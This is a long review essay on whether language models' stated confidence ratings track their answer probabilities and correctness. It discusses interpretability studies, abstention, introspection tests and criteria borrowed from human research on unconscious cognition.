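Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how well it does on familiar kinds of question much as an outside observer could, but that on unfamiliar questions it can rely only on how strongly it favours one answer. That signal doesn't distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. Caziot and Mamassian proposed that people's confidence may follow self-consistency for the same reason. The result means that if a test of trained confidence uses questions similar to the training questions, a model can appear to recognise its confident mistakes and then fail to do so on a new subject. The study covers only small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models might generalise better.

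Consistency doesn't explain Kumaran's results, even though a model might be expected to stand by answers it gives consistently. Consistency comes from the same option probabilities as answer probability, and the two usually rise together. Stated confidence still predicted whether the model would commit after Kumaran controlled for answer probability.

### How closely ratings follow probabilities

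Without special training, a model's confidence ratings correlate only weakly with its answer probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tests with fixed options, the models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the average correlation between rating and probability across questions was 0.135.

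The two signals could share a source and still correlate this weakly, because the ratings may be so uniformly high that they barely differ between questions, as with the Qwen2.5 models described earlier. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel" for this reason, and they found that the spread of the confidence scores explained much of how well the two signals agreed. The probabilities can also vary too little. In models trained to follow instructions, they were often close to 1, which leaves little variation for the ratings to correlate with.

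These instruction-trained models had slightly higher correlations than the base models they came from (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that was not quite significant). But their stated confidence was significantly worse calibrated. It differed from their accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for the base models. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could raise the ratings without making them agree better with the probabilities. On one test, which involved humorous changes to names, ratings and probabilities agreed well although the models did poorly. Agreement between the two signals therefore doesn't guarantee that either is right.

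The size of the disagreement also depends on how hard the questions are. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that five small models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their answer probability. On four easier tests, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. The models' answer probabilities fell on the harder questions, but their stated confidence stayed high.

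### The same answers, measured differently

Any comparison of the two signals depends on how researchers measure them. The probability a model assigns to an answer changes with the text that comes before it. To test how much this matters, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five open models answer questions from four datasets in their own words and state their confidence. They then kept the answers, the stated confidence and the marking the same, and changed only the prompt that came before each answer when they measured its probability.

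| Prompt before the answer | AUROC of answer probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| The question with an instruction to give a short answer | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| The original prompt, which asked for an answer and a confidence | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones with the first prompt, but the last prompt gives the opposite result. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the evidence was strong enough to say that the better signal had switched. There were also 8 clear switches in which signal was better calibrated. The average answer probability rose from 0.15 after the question alone to 0.73 after the original prompt. One likely reason is that a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer partly reflects how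 the model phrases its replies.

This is a serious problem for studies that report only that they compared "answer probability" with "stated confidence", but a smaller one for Kumaran's main result. The decision-truth gap for stated confidence doesn't involve answer probability. The residual analysis does, but it used multiple-choice questions, and Kumaran read each probability where the model gave its answer. When Kim and Kang repeated their test with multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt moved the difference in AUROC by only 0.04 on average and never changed which signal was better. A poor measure of answer probability would also have left some information about correctness in the residual, and Kumaran found none.

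The results for reasoning models are less certain. Several of the differences between the two signals were only 0.05 to 0.08, about as large as the 0.06 that Kumaran gained on SuperGPQA by reading the probabilities slightly later. It is too early to conclude from four cases out of seven that stated confidence predicts correctness better in these models.

How researchers mark answers and process the probabilities can also matter. Kim and Kang found that requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the difference in calibration between the signals by 0.18 on average when they read the probabilities after the question alone, but by less than 0.01 when they used the original prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the choice of how to rescale the probabilities over the options changed their calibration error by 0.15 on average, enough to reverse many comparisons.

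Stated confidence also depends on the form of the answer. When Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate, ratings were 11 points higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for another accepted form. That is about twice the difference between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, which was less than 6 points. For answers a model has just produced, Kim and Kang recommend measuring the probability after the prompt that produced them, since that is how the model will be used.

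### Do small models know they are wrong?

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) makes a stronger claim about models that answer questions about images. The study tested only two models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about two billion parameters. It asked them to identify the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options each time. It used the original of each photograph and 18 degraded versions, with effects such as blur, glare and poor light.

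Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and its AUROC was usually close to 0.5. The average probability of the words in its answers had an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions. SmolVLM almost never gave a number when asked for its confidence, so its stated confidence could hardly be tested. Its word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well than Qwen2-VL's, and in several conditions the result could have been due to chance.

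Qwen2-VL's impressive figures are based on very few mistakes. The model got 99% of the original photographs right, so its AUROC of 0.92 for them is based on about one wrong answer. The same is true of the figures for slightly darkened and strongly rotated photographs. These are three of the four conditions in which Ferdous considers the difference between the signals statistically robust. With strong glare, the model made about 13 mistakes, and the AUROC was 0.91 for probability and 0.69 for stated confidence. This is better evidence that the probabilities contained information missing from the stated confidence.

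In very dark photographs, the model was wrong 78% of the time, yet its probabilities and stated confidence both stayed high. The AUROC was 0.62 for probability and 0.68 for stated confidence. The claim that the model knows when it is wrong therefore doesn't hold for these photographs. If it did know, this condition should have shown it most clearly, but the probabilities gave little sign of it. The claim that the model "cannot say so" is also too strong, because Ferdous chose one way of asking for its confidence after a trial with five photographs, and acknowledges that the wording may have encouraged the nearly constant replies.

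Even where the probabilities separate right from wrong answers, this shows only that a researcher can use them to find mistakes, not that the model can use them. Brain signals that follow unreported errors raise the same problem. Kumaran trained a probe on Gemma 4's activity just after each answer. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66, no better than the model's ratings and answer probabilities combined. A second probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the combined signals. This larger model's activity therefore held extra information about whether it would abstain, but the probe found none about whether its answer was right.

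A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, and current models differ widely in how often they do. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The lowest rate on the firm's current list is 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If two models each failed to answer 400 questions correctly, a model with a 59% rate would give 236 wrong answers and a model with a 4% rate would give 16.

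A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model can tell which answers it knows. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and the rate doesn't count the right answers a model withholds. GPT-4o withheld many in the abstention study. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, while Claude Fable 5.2, which gets the most questions right (79%), is not among the three lowest. The rate can also change with a model's settings. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, nearly three times its current figure at medium effort. If both figures come from the same version of the test, the model may just be more likely to answer at high effort, with no difference in how well it recognises what it doesn't know.

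## Where does a language model's stated confidence come from?

A language model might base its stated confidence directly on its answer probability, as a first-order theory would suggest. Or it might judge the finished answer separately, using partly different information, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model. The weak correlation between stated confidence and answer probability doesn't settle the question. Researchers studying people have mostly had to choose between these theories from behaviour, but in an open language model they can record the activity that leads to a rating, change it, and see whether the rating changes too.

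### A rating prepared before the request

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence in an answer. The model first answered trivia questions. A new prompt then showed it each question and its answer, followed by a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence labels, and the text "Confidence:". The model might evaluate the answer at the line break, before reading the instructions, or only after reading them.

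The order of the text helps distinguish these possibilities, because Gemma's activity at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. At the line break after the answer, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the activity there influences the rating, the model must have started evaluating the answer before anyone asked it to.

The researchers tested this in several ways:

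- **Steering** worked much as in the abstention study. They took the average difference in activity between 25 answers rated "almost certain" and 25 rated "no chance", all of them correct, so the pattern couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them.
- **Patching** copies activity from a normal run into a damaged one. When the researchers replaced the answer with an average of other answers, the ratings fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought them partly back.
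- **Noising** replaces the activity at one token with an average over many questions. Doing this at the line break partly disrupted the ratings.
- **Swapping** moves activity from one question to another. When an answer with a high rating received the line-break activity of an answer with a low rating, its rating fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had smaller effects.

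The swaps are the most convincing of these results, because if the line break held only the content of the answer, activity from an unrelated question should have disrupted the rating without pushing it in a particular direction. None of the interventions had a comparable effect at the next token. They did work at the final colon, but in later layers. Steering, for example, worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it when it has to give a rating.

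They also blocked attention, the mechanism by which a token uses information from earlier ones. With a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, preventing the final token from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Most ratings therefore stayed the same without direct access to the line break, and with the original long prompt, blocking that access had no effect at all. The instructions in the long prompt contain more than a hundred tokens, and the model could have passed the information on or evaluated the answer afresh at any of them. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe stored confidence as the dominant route but not the only one.

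Their claim that the model evaluates its answer automatically while producing it goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed. The model was rereading its answer, and the prompt began by telling it that it would see an answer it had given before, which might have encouraged an evaluation. The results show that the model evaluates an answer before it reaches the request for a rating, but not that it does so whenever it writes an ordinary reply.

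The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, which reasons before answering. In Magistral, adding noise at the line break had no effect, possibly because information about confidence had already spread through the written reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether the stored confidence is just the answer probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, and activity at the line break explained a further 38%. The 10% is limited evidence because the ratings were not very stable. The rating the model had given along with its original answer explained only 40% of the variation in its later rating of the same answer. The model's activity at the token just before the answer determines the first token of its reply, but steering, patching and noising there did not noticeably change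 the rating. This is better evidence that the stored confidence is not simply read from the answer probability.

So the rating reflects something that answer probability does not, but part of this could be a consistent error, such as overrating familiar answers. The ratings were no better than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 for the ratings and 0.75 for answer probability.

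### Flagging its own errors

If a model judges its answers separately, it should sometimes conclude that an answer it has just given is wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B answered each question and rated its confidence. It then received the question and its answer again, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer.

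Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at first. It approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. These figures imply that about 84% of the answers it flagged as wrong were actually wrong.

The researchers then compared how well the two confidence signals predicted correctness with how well they predicted the model's own verdict. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Signal | Was the answer right? (all answers) | Did the model flag it? (wrong answers only) |
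|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Answer probability | 0.76 | 0.48 |

A second analysis in the same paper gives 0.70 and 0.53 for the last column, which leads to the same conclusion. Among wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would flag, while answer probability barely did. Noise alone can't explain this weak result, because answer probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did.

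This is good evidence that stated confidence is a different signal, but not that it contains better information. Every answer in the last column is wrong, so the only thing left to predict is the model's verdict on it. The same model produces both the stated confidence and the verdict, and they could agree because they share a mistake. Suppose someone believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. She'll rate that answer highly and approve it when asked again. Her rating predicts her verdict very well, but neither adds any evidence about which city is the capital beyond her original answer.

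To show that stated confidence contains better information, researchers would have to show that adding it to answer probability improves predictions of correctness. Two signals with nearly equal AUROCs can predict correctness better together than alone if they detect different errors. In Kumaran's study of commitment, however, the part of stated confidence that answer probability didn't explain didn't predict correctness in models that answered directly. The study used multiple-choice questions, so the result might differ for open trivia questions.

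Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a first-order system can't detect its own errors, because it always chooses the answer it considers most probable. This holds only when there are two options. In trivia, the most probable answer can still have less than a 50% chance of being right, and the model should then call it probably wrong. A first-order system could therefore flag errors as Gemma did, so the evidence against a first-order account is the 0.48 in the table.

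The model's second answers are a more direct sign of extra information. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, and chance in sampling can't explain the rise because the researchers had switched off randomness. But the second answers were usually longer and often included some reasoning, which gave the model more computation. The marking may also explain part of the rise. GPT-4o marked both sets of answers, and its marks matched those from simple text matching on 93% of the first answers but only 84% of the second.

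Activity at the line break after the answer, before the model had reached the request for a verdict, predicted the verdict even better than stated confidence did. Among wrong answers, a probe trained on this activity predicted which ones the model would flag with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence and answer probability combined. Patching suggested that the model can use this information. Averaging out the answer reduced the model's d' for detecting errors from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break alone raised it to 0.89. Yet averaging out only the line break did not impair error detection. The last token of the answer seems to hold much of the same information, so the model can use one copy if the other is removed.

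The paper's boldest claim is that this activity also predicts which errors the model can correct. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's other signals did no better than chance. This advantage is small, and a classifier that used only word frequencies and text lengths reached 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right, though possibly on a different set of questions.

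The probe did much better, at 0.81 to 0.86, when the model corrected wrong answers that GPT-4o had written. But the model had answered most of those questions correctly itself, so the probe may have picked up whether the model knew the answer. Gemma also approved 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of GPT-4o's most plausible ones. This gap is hard to interpret for the same reason. Gemma had gotten every question in the first group wrong, so it may have approved more of those answers because it didn't know the right ones.

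### The folded X without noise

In the folded X-pattern, confidence in right answers rises as the stimulus gets stronger, while confidence in wrong answers falls. The pattern offers a way to study answer probability itself. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for it in models that can process images, in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. The models judged which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more round or more angular.

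The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the two answers' logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. If there are only two possible answers, a gap of 0 means 50% each, and a gap of 2 means about 88% for the preferred answer.

The folded X depends on noise in the evidence, but these models produce the same logits every time they process the same image. The researchers therefore made many images at each level of difficulty that differed only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the random grain of the patches or the exact position of the circles. Some of these details pushed the model towards the wrong answer, as noise does in a person. But unlike a person, who may get the same image right on a second viewing, the model will repeat its error with exactly the same confidence.

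Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed the folded X in all three tasks. In the contrast task, when the difference in contrast grew by 0.1, the average gap rose by about 0.81 for right answers and fell by about 0.11 for wrong ones (slopes of +8.08 and −1.11). Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger gap were also more likely to be right. The pattern appeared in nearly every test of three other models. One exception was Gemma 3 12B in the contrast task, where the line for wrong answers was flat.

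The pattern also appeared when Qwen judged which of two cities had more people. The model was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs, and the true difference in population predicted its individual choices poorly. Even so, its gaps rose with that difference when it was right and fell when it was wrong. This matters because answering the question requires memory, as most questions to chatbots do.

The folded X disappeared in a harder visual task. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about computer-drawn scenes blurred to different degrees, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects. At the same level of blur, right answers still tended to have larger gaps than wrong ones. But as the images became sharper, the gap for wrong answers stayed about the same in three of the four comparisons and rose in the fourth, which tested Qwen on counting.

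Kumaran and colleagues say this is inconclusive, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory no longer makes a clear prediction. Rausch and Zehetleitner's explanation for human data may also apply here. Blur is visible, so a model that takes it into account could reasonably be more confident in its errors on sharp images than on blurred ones. Either way, the test is informative only where researchers can specify the evidence for each answer, and they can't do this for much of what people ask language models.

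When the folded X appears, it can't distinguish first-order from second-order confidence, in models or in people. It also concerns the logits behind the model's choice rather than its stated confidence. A model could have a first-order signal in its logits and still make a separate judgment when asked for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both exist.

A model can also have a signal that ranks its answers well and still use a poor cut-off for withholding them. In a follow-up to the contrast task, the researchers told Qwen to withhold any answer it thought had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, mostly those with the smallest gaps. Of the answers it gave, 99.95% were right, but so were 91.2% of those it withheld.

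### Does the model examine itself?

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind is the first author of these three studies and of the two abstention studies described earlier. Google DeepMind also develops Gemma, the main model in several of them. The studies share methods and some prompts and data, so a weakness in one could affect the others. Other groups can repeat most of the experiments because the weights of Gemma and Qwen are public.

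*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions a broader claim, that language models can observe their own internal states. It sets two conditions for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires that a model's report depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. Second-order computation requires that the report come from a state that represents another of the model's states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing".

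Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to two kinds of experiment. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activity. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels at least as well, so the models could have predicted them from the input alone. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

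In the other kind of experiment, researchers add a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices an injected "thought". This meets the first condition, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd without identifying what it is. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt urged the model to talk about a concept and nothing was injected. The models often reported injections in these trials too. With one wording that offered both explanations, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified 40% of real injections but attributed 38% to the prompt.

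Neither experiment involved confidence in an answer, so the results don't directly contradict the confidence studies. But those studies still have trouble meeting the first condition, because another model that read the question and answer in the prompt might give much the same ratings. In the error-detection study, word frequencies and text lengths hardly predicted the verdicts. This rules out crude cues, but not the possibility that a second capable model could infer the same verdicts. Steering shows that a state influences the rating, but not that the state contains anything an outsider couldn't work out.

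In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models which of two sentences or words was better, and checked whether the replies matched the probabilities the models gave to the same text. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. Researchers could test confidence similarly by having a nearly identical model rate the first model's answers. If the first model's own ratings predicted its errors no better than the other model's ratings did, they would give no sign of privileged access.

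The second condition is stricter than what Fleming and Daw mean by "second-order". In their model, judging one's own choice is much like judging someone else's. A language model could be second-order in that sense by assessing how well an answer fits a question, whoever wrote the answer. The objection therefore doesn't affect the finding that stated confidence draws on more than answer probability. But it undermines the further claim by Kumaran and colleagues that the ratings reflect "sophisticated self-evaluation", if that means the model is examining its own processing.

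Singh and colleagues also describe stronger evidence, such as a model using the internal state for other purposes like hedging or calibration. The confidence studies offer some evidence of this, since activity at the line break affects both ratings and verdicts. Researchers should also be able to separate what the state represents from the cue that triggers it. For confidence, they could test wrong answers that look familiar and right answers that look obscure. If the activity tracked familiarity, it would not represent the chance of being right.

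A newer method looks inside the model for a shared cause of its choices and its descriptions of the preferences behind them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked them to describe those preferences. They scored how much each part of the added training contributed to the choices and to the descriptions. The two sets of scores were more alike in models that described their preferences accurately (average similarity 0.34) than in models that didn't (0.08).

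The method's results would need to be interpreted differently if it were applied to confidence. A description of a preference should come from the same source as the choices it describes, but a confidence rating that came entirely from the source of the answer would share that source's mistakes. For a rating to help catch errors, it must be based partly on the process that produced the answer, so that it concerns that answer, and be partly independent of that process.

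## Which criteria for preferring one measure carry over to language models?

A confidence rating may draw on more than the answer probability does, but that doesn't make it the better measure. Psychologists who study unconscious perception and learning have proposed criteria for choosing between measures that disagree. They designed most of these criteria to find out whether people are aware of what they know. For language models, we can set aside the question of awareness and use the criteria to find out what each measure is evidence of.

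### All the relevant knowledge and nothing else

In 1988 Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle proposed that a measure of awareness should be exhaustive, capturing all the relevant conscious knowledge, and exclusive, capturing nothing else. Suppose a person presses the right key more often than chance but says she saw nothing. Her report shows that she was unaware only if she would have reported any awareness she had. *Measuring unconscious cognition* states more precisely that an exhaustive measure must change whenever the amount of conscious information changes. If she says "nothing" until she sees quite clearly, her reports can't distinguish faint awareness from none. In a commentary on an experiment with briefly flashed words, Fisk and Haase (2015) argue that without an exhaustive measure, apparent unconscious perception may be awareness that the researchers failed to detect.

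*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* divides exhaustiveness into two requirements: a measure has to draw on the right cues and be reliable enough to register them. The paper treats exclusiveness as desirable but not strictly necessary, because if unconscious knowledge can only raise a reading, a reading of zero still rules out awareness.

No human measure is clearly both exhaustive and exclusive. Jimenez and colleagues consider forced choice nearly exhaustive, because even weak awareness should improve people's choices. But it isn't exclusive, because unconscious perception could improve them too. Reports aren't exhaustive, because cautious people leave out what they are unsure of. They may not be exclusive either, since people sometimes justify a choice by citing knowledge they don't have.

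Researchers can test both criteria on a language model if they replace "conscious knowledge" with "evidence that the answer is right". Stated confidence isn't exclusive, since Kumaran found that part of it predicts commitment but not correctness. In several comparisons this part was slightly misleading, because answers with less of it were right more often.

Researchers can test whether a signal is exhaustive by comparing it with what a probe finds in the model's internal activity. In the Gemma 4 work described earlier, the internal activity contained a good deal of information about later abstention that was absent from the model's ratings and answer probabilities, but the probes found nothing extra about correctness. This method can show that a signal is incomplete but not that it is complete, because a better probe might find more.

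### Reliability without repetition

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) and *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) propose more practical criteria. The second paper says a measure of awareness should be reliable, relevant, immediate and sensitive.

Newell and Shanks call a measure reliable if it is unaffected by anything that doesn't also affect the behaviour itself, such as a wish to please the experimenter. Bets in the Iowa gambling task, the card game described earlier, seem to fail this test, because loss aversion can lower a bet without affecting the choice of deck. Newell and Shanks report that when Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks ran the task in a way that avoided loss aversion, people's bets closely matched their choices.

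Psychologists more often use "reliability" to mean getting the same result twice, as in the test-retest figures for M-ratio given earlier. This kind of reliability is uninformative for a language model whose temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero, because the model gives essentially the same reply to the same prompt every time. Even a model that answers "95%" to every question would be perfectly reliable in this sense.

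A better test is to ask the same question in different words. After removing any shift that affects all questions equally, a researcher can calculate:

reliability = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance between wordings)

Suppose a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points between questions and 10 points between different wordings of the same question. The reliability of a rating from a single wording is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. If the effects of the wordings are independent, averaging the ratings from four wordings reduces the variance due to wording from 100 to 25 and raises reliability to 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8.

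The new wordings must leave the task unchanged. A warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry" gives a model a reason to withhold more answers, so a change in abstention wouldn't show that the measure is unreliable. Switching from verbal labels to numbers should matter much less, but it mattered a lot in Kumaran's data. Labels contributed most to predicting abstention in the two Gemma models, while numbers contributed most in GPT-4o and Qwen. On one test, more than 98% of Gemma 4's numerical ratings were 100, so they were nearly useless there.

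Answer probability needs the same test, because Kim and Kang found that it can change greatly with the prompt even when the answer stays the same.

### Asking about the right thing

A measure is relevant if it concerns the information that people used. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that position had influenced them. The experiment became a famous example of people not knowing why they do things.

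Newell and Shanks defend the shoppers' explanation of their choice. People usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the previous one and preferred the newer pair unless it seemed worse, they would end up with the last. They would then have been judging quality, as they said. Position would have mattered only because it set the order, so it would have been the wrong thing for the researchers to ask about.

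Shanks and St. John find a similar problem in a 1987 experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues. People pressed a key to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. The target's position on every seventh trial could be worked out from its positions on four of the previous six. People became faster on these trials over thousands of repetitions, but nobody could state a rule. However, they didn't need a complete rule to speed up. If the target was in one particular quarter on the sixth trial, there was about a two-thirds chance, rather than a half, that it would be in one of two particular quarters on the seventh. Someone who had noticed only this would have been faster, but the researchers would still have classed her as unaware.

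Relevance matters just as much for a model, because a probe may measure whether the model would repeat its answer, and an answer's probability may partly reflect how the answer is worded.

Researchers can also check which information a model used by changing its internal activity, as in the patching and swapping experiments. In people, they can change the stimuli or briefly disturb a brain area, but they can't copy one person's evaluation of an answer into another trial. Relevance is therefore easier to test in open models than in people.

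### Asking at the right time

Newell and Shanks recommend measuring awareness during the behaviour or soon after it, before people forget. But asking people about their awareness can change what they notice. Shanks and St. John cite an experiment on learning which stimuli go together. In a test afterwards, people seemed to be aware of 18% of the pairings. When the researchers had also asked about awareness during the learning, the figure was 77%.

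Researchers can largely avoid this trade-off with a language model. They can copy the conversation, ask for a rating in one copy, and offer the option to abstain in the other, so the rating can't influence the decision to abstain. Forgetting isn't a problem either, because both copies contain the question.

The two copies don't show what a model would do in an ordinary conversation, where it can see its earlier rating. A model that has just said "95%" may be less likely to withdraw its answer, because doing so would look inconsistent with the rating. Researchers who want to know how a product behaves should therefore test that sequence too. For models that reason before answering, the answer probabilities also depend on where in the reasoning researchers read them.

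### Making it easy to show knowledge

A sensitive measure gives people as good a chance to show what they know as the original task did. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that people in the Iowa gambling task favoured the good decks before they knew which decks were good. They measured this knowledge by asking people to say everything they knew about the game. By this measure, people began to suspect which decks were better after about 50 cards on average, and nobody did before card 30.

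Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more specific questions, including which deck people would choose if they could use only one from then on. After 20 cards, 85% named a good deck. Newell and Shanks add that the early preference for good decks in the 1997 study wasn't statistically significant. The matter isn't completely settled, because a small study of a modified version of the game found that people chose well before they were aware of which decks were good, even when awareness was tested with the more specific questions.

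Open-ended questions also underestimate what people know about letter strings that follow hidden rules. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, describe an experiment in which people classified 63% of strings correctly. Applying the rules they had written down gave only 53% correct. In another experiment, people marked the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and these marks accounted for how accurately they classified the strings.

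A model may similarly fail to show doubt because the rating scale is poor. If the model reports at least 90% confidence in nearly every answer, a researcher could show it two of its answers and ask which is more likely to be right, as Caziot and Mamassian did with people. The researcher should present each pair in both orders, in case the model tends to pick whichever answer comes first. If ratings, comparisons and several wordings all fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, it is more reasonable to conclude that the model can't report the difference.

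### Guesses and zero correlations

Dienes and colleagues (1995), in *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, used two criteria based on confidence. Under the guessing criterion, people have knowledge they don't know they have if the answers they call guesses are right more often than chance. Under the zero-correlation criterion, people are unaware of what they know if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. People who had learned an artificial grammar met the guessing criterion, classifying strings well above chance even when they believed they were guessing.

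Both criteria depend on how people use the scale. If someone says "guess" whenever she is less than 70% sure, her guesses should beat chance. If she gives every answer the same rating, her confidence can't track her accuracy.

The second problem is common in language models. The first takes a different form, because model outputs rarely label an answer as a guess. Open-ended questions also have no obvious chance level to compare with.

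A modified guessing criterion works better and doesn't depend on what the model means by "guess". A researcher can take all the answers a model rates at 95% and check whether those with higher answer probabilities are right more often. If they are, answer probability contains evidence that the rating leaves out. The researcher can also do the reverse, by taking answers with a probability near 0.62 and checking whether the rating separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

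Dienes and Berry defend the original criteria on different grounds. They argue that a dividing line is psychologically real if the knowledge on each side of it behaves differently. They suggest, for example, that knowledge people don't know they have is harder to transfer to new tasks. Researchers could run a similar test on models. If a model couldn't apply the facts it states with low confidence to a new context, low stated confidence would mark a real difference in its knowledge. If it could, low stated confidence might reflect only how the model uses the scale.

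### Paying for the truth

Methods such as matching probability pay people most, on average, for an honest report of their confidence. Points in a prompt give a language model no comparable reason to be accurate, but developers can create a real incentive during training by basing the reward on the accuracy of the rating. One possible reward is:

reward = 1 − (result − stated confidence)²

Suppose a model's reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its confidence rating and the result, where the result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 62% chance of being right, a model that states 62% gets an average reward of 0.764, and one that states 95% gets 0.656. Over many answers, training should therefore push the rating towards 62%.

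But training changes the model, whereas we pay a person for accuracy in the hope of learning what she already believed. A model trained for accuracy may acquire a new way of producing ratings, and we can't use those ratings to learn what its old ones meant. The benefit of training may also be limited to questions like those in training, as it largely was in the experiments by Yax and colleagues.

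### Using what one knows

Another approach is to credit people with the knowledge they can use. Researchers take this approach when they infer an animal's confidence from its choice to opt out. They have also used it to test people's awareness by asking them not to act on something they have just seen.

Sandberg, Del Pin and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task*, flashed a word for up to 200 milliseconds and then showed 16 people its first three letters. The participants had to complete these with any word except the one they had just seen. After "market", for example, they could write "march". When no word had appeared, they wrote the word that would have been forbidden 12% of the time. When a word had appeared, they wrote it more than 12% of the time both after reporting no experience of it and after reporting a weak glimpse. They avoided it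 only when they had seen it more clearly.

So failing to use information doesn't show a complete lack of awareness. People may not have trusted their glimpse, or may not have realised it was influencing them. But the experiment doesn't show that they were aware of the word itself. The instructions defined a weak glimpse as a feeling that something had appeared, without any content, so people may have noticed a flash while the word influenced them unconsciously.

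Language models use some information about correctness when they decide whether to abstain. In Kumaran's study, every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every test. The difference was 3 to 22 percentage points for models that answered directly and 5 to 26 for those that reasoned first. Abstention is therefore a sign that an answer is wrong, but often a weak one.

Kumaran also estimated how much each signal contributed to predicting these outcomes in the models that answered directly. For correctness, answer probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the signals could explain together, while the ratings typically added about 2%. For abstention, the more useful of the two kinds of rating alone accounted for 16% to 64%, and answer probability for less than 25%. Stated confidence is therefore the better measure if the criterion is what guides behaviour, while answer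 probability is better if the criterion is correctness.

The way researchers process a signal can make it seem less involved in behaviour than it is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o's raw answer probabilities explained 6% of the variation in abstention. Rescaling the probabilities to match accuracy raised this to 15%.

Steering gives more direct evidence than a correlation does that a model uses an internal state, but it may be unclear whether that state represents confidence, as in the experiment with Gemma.

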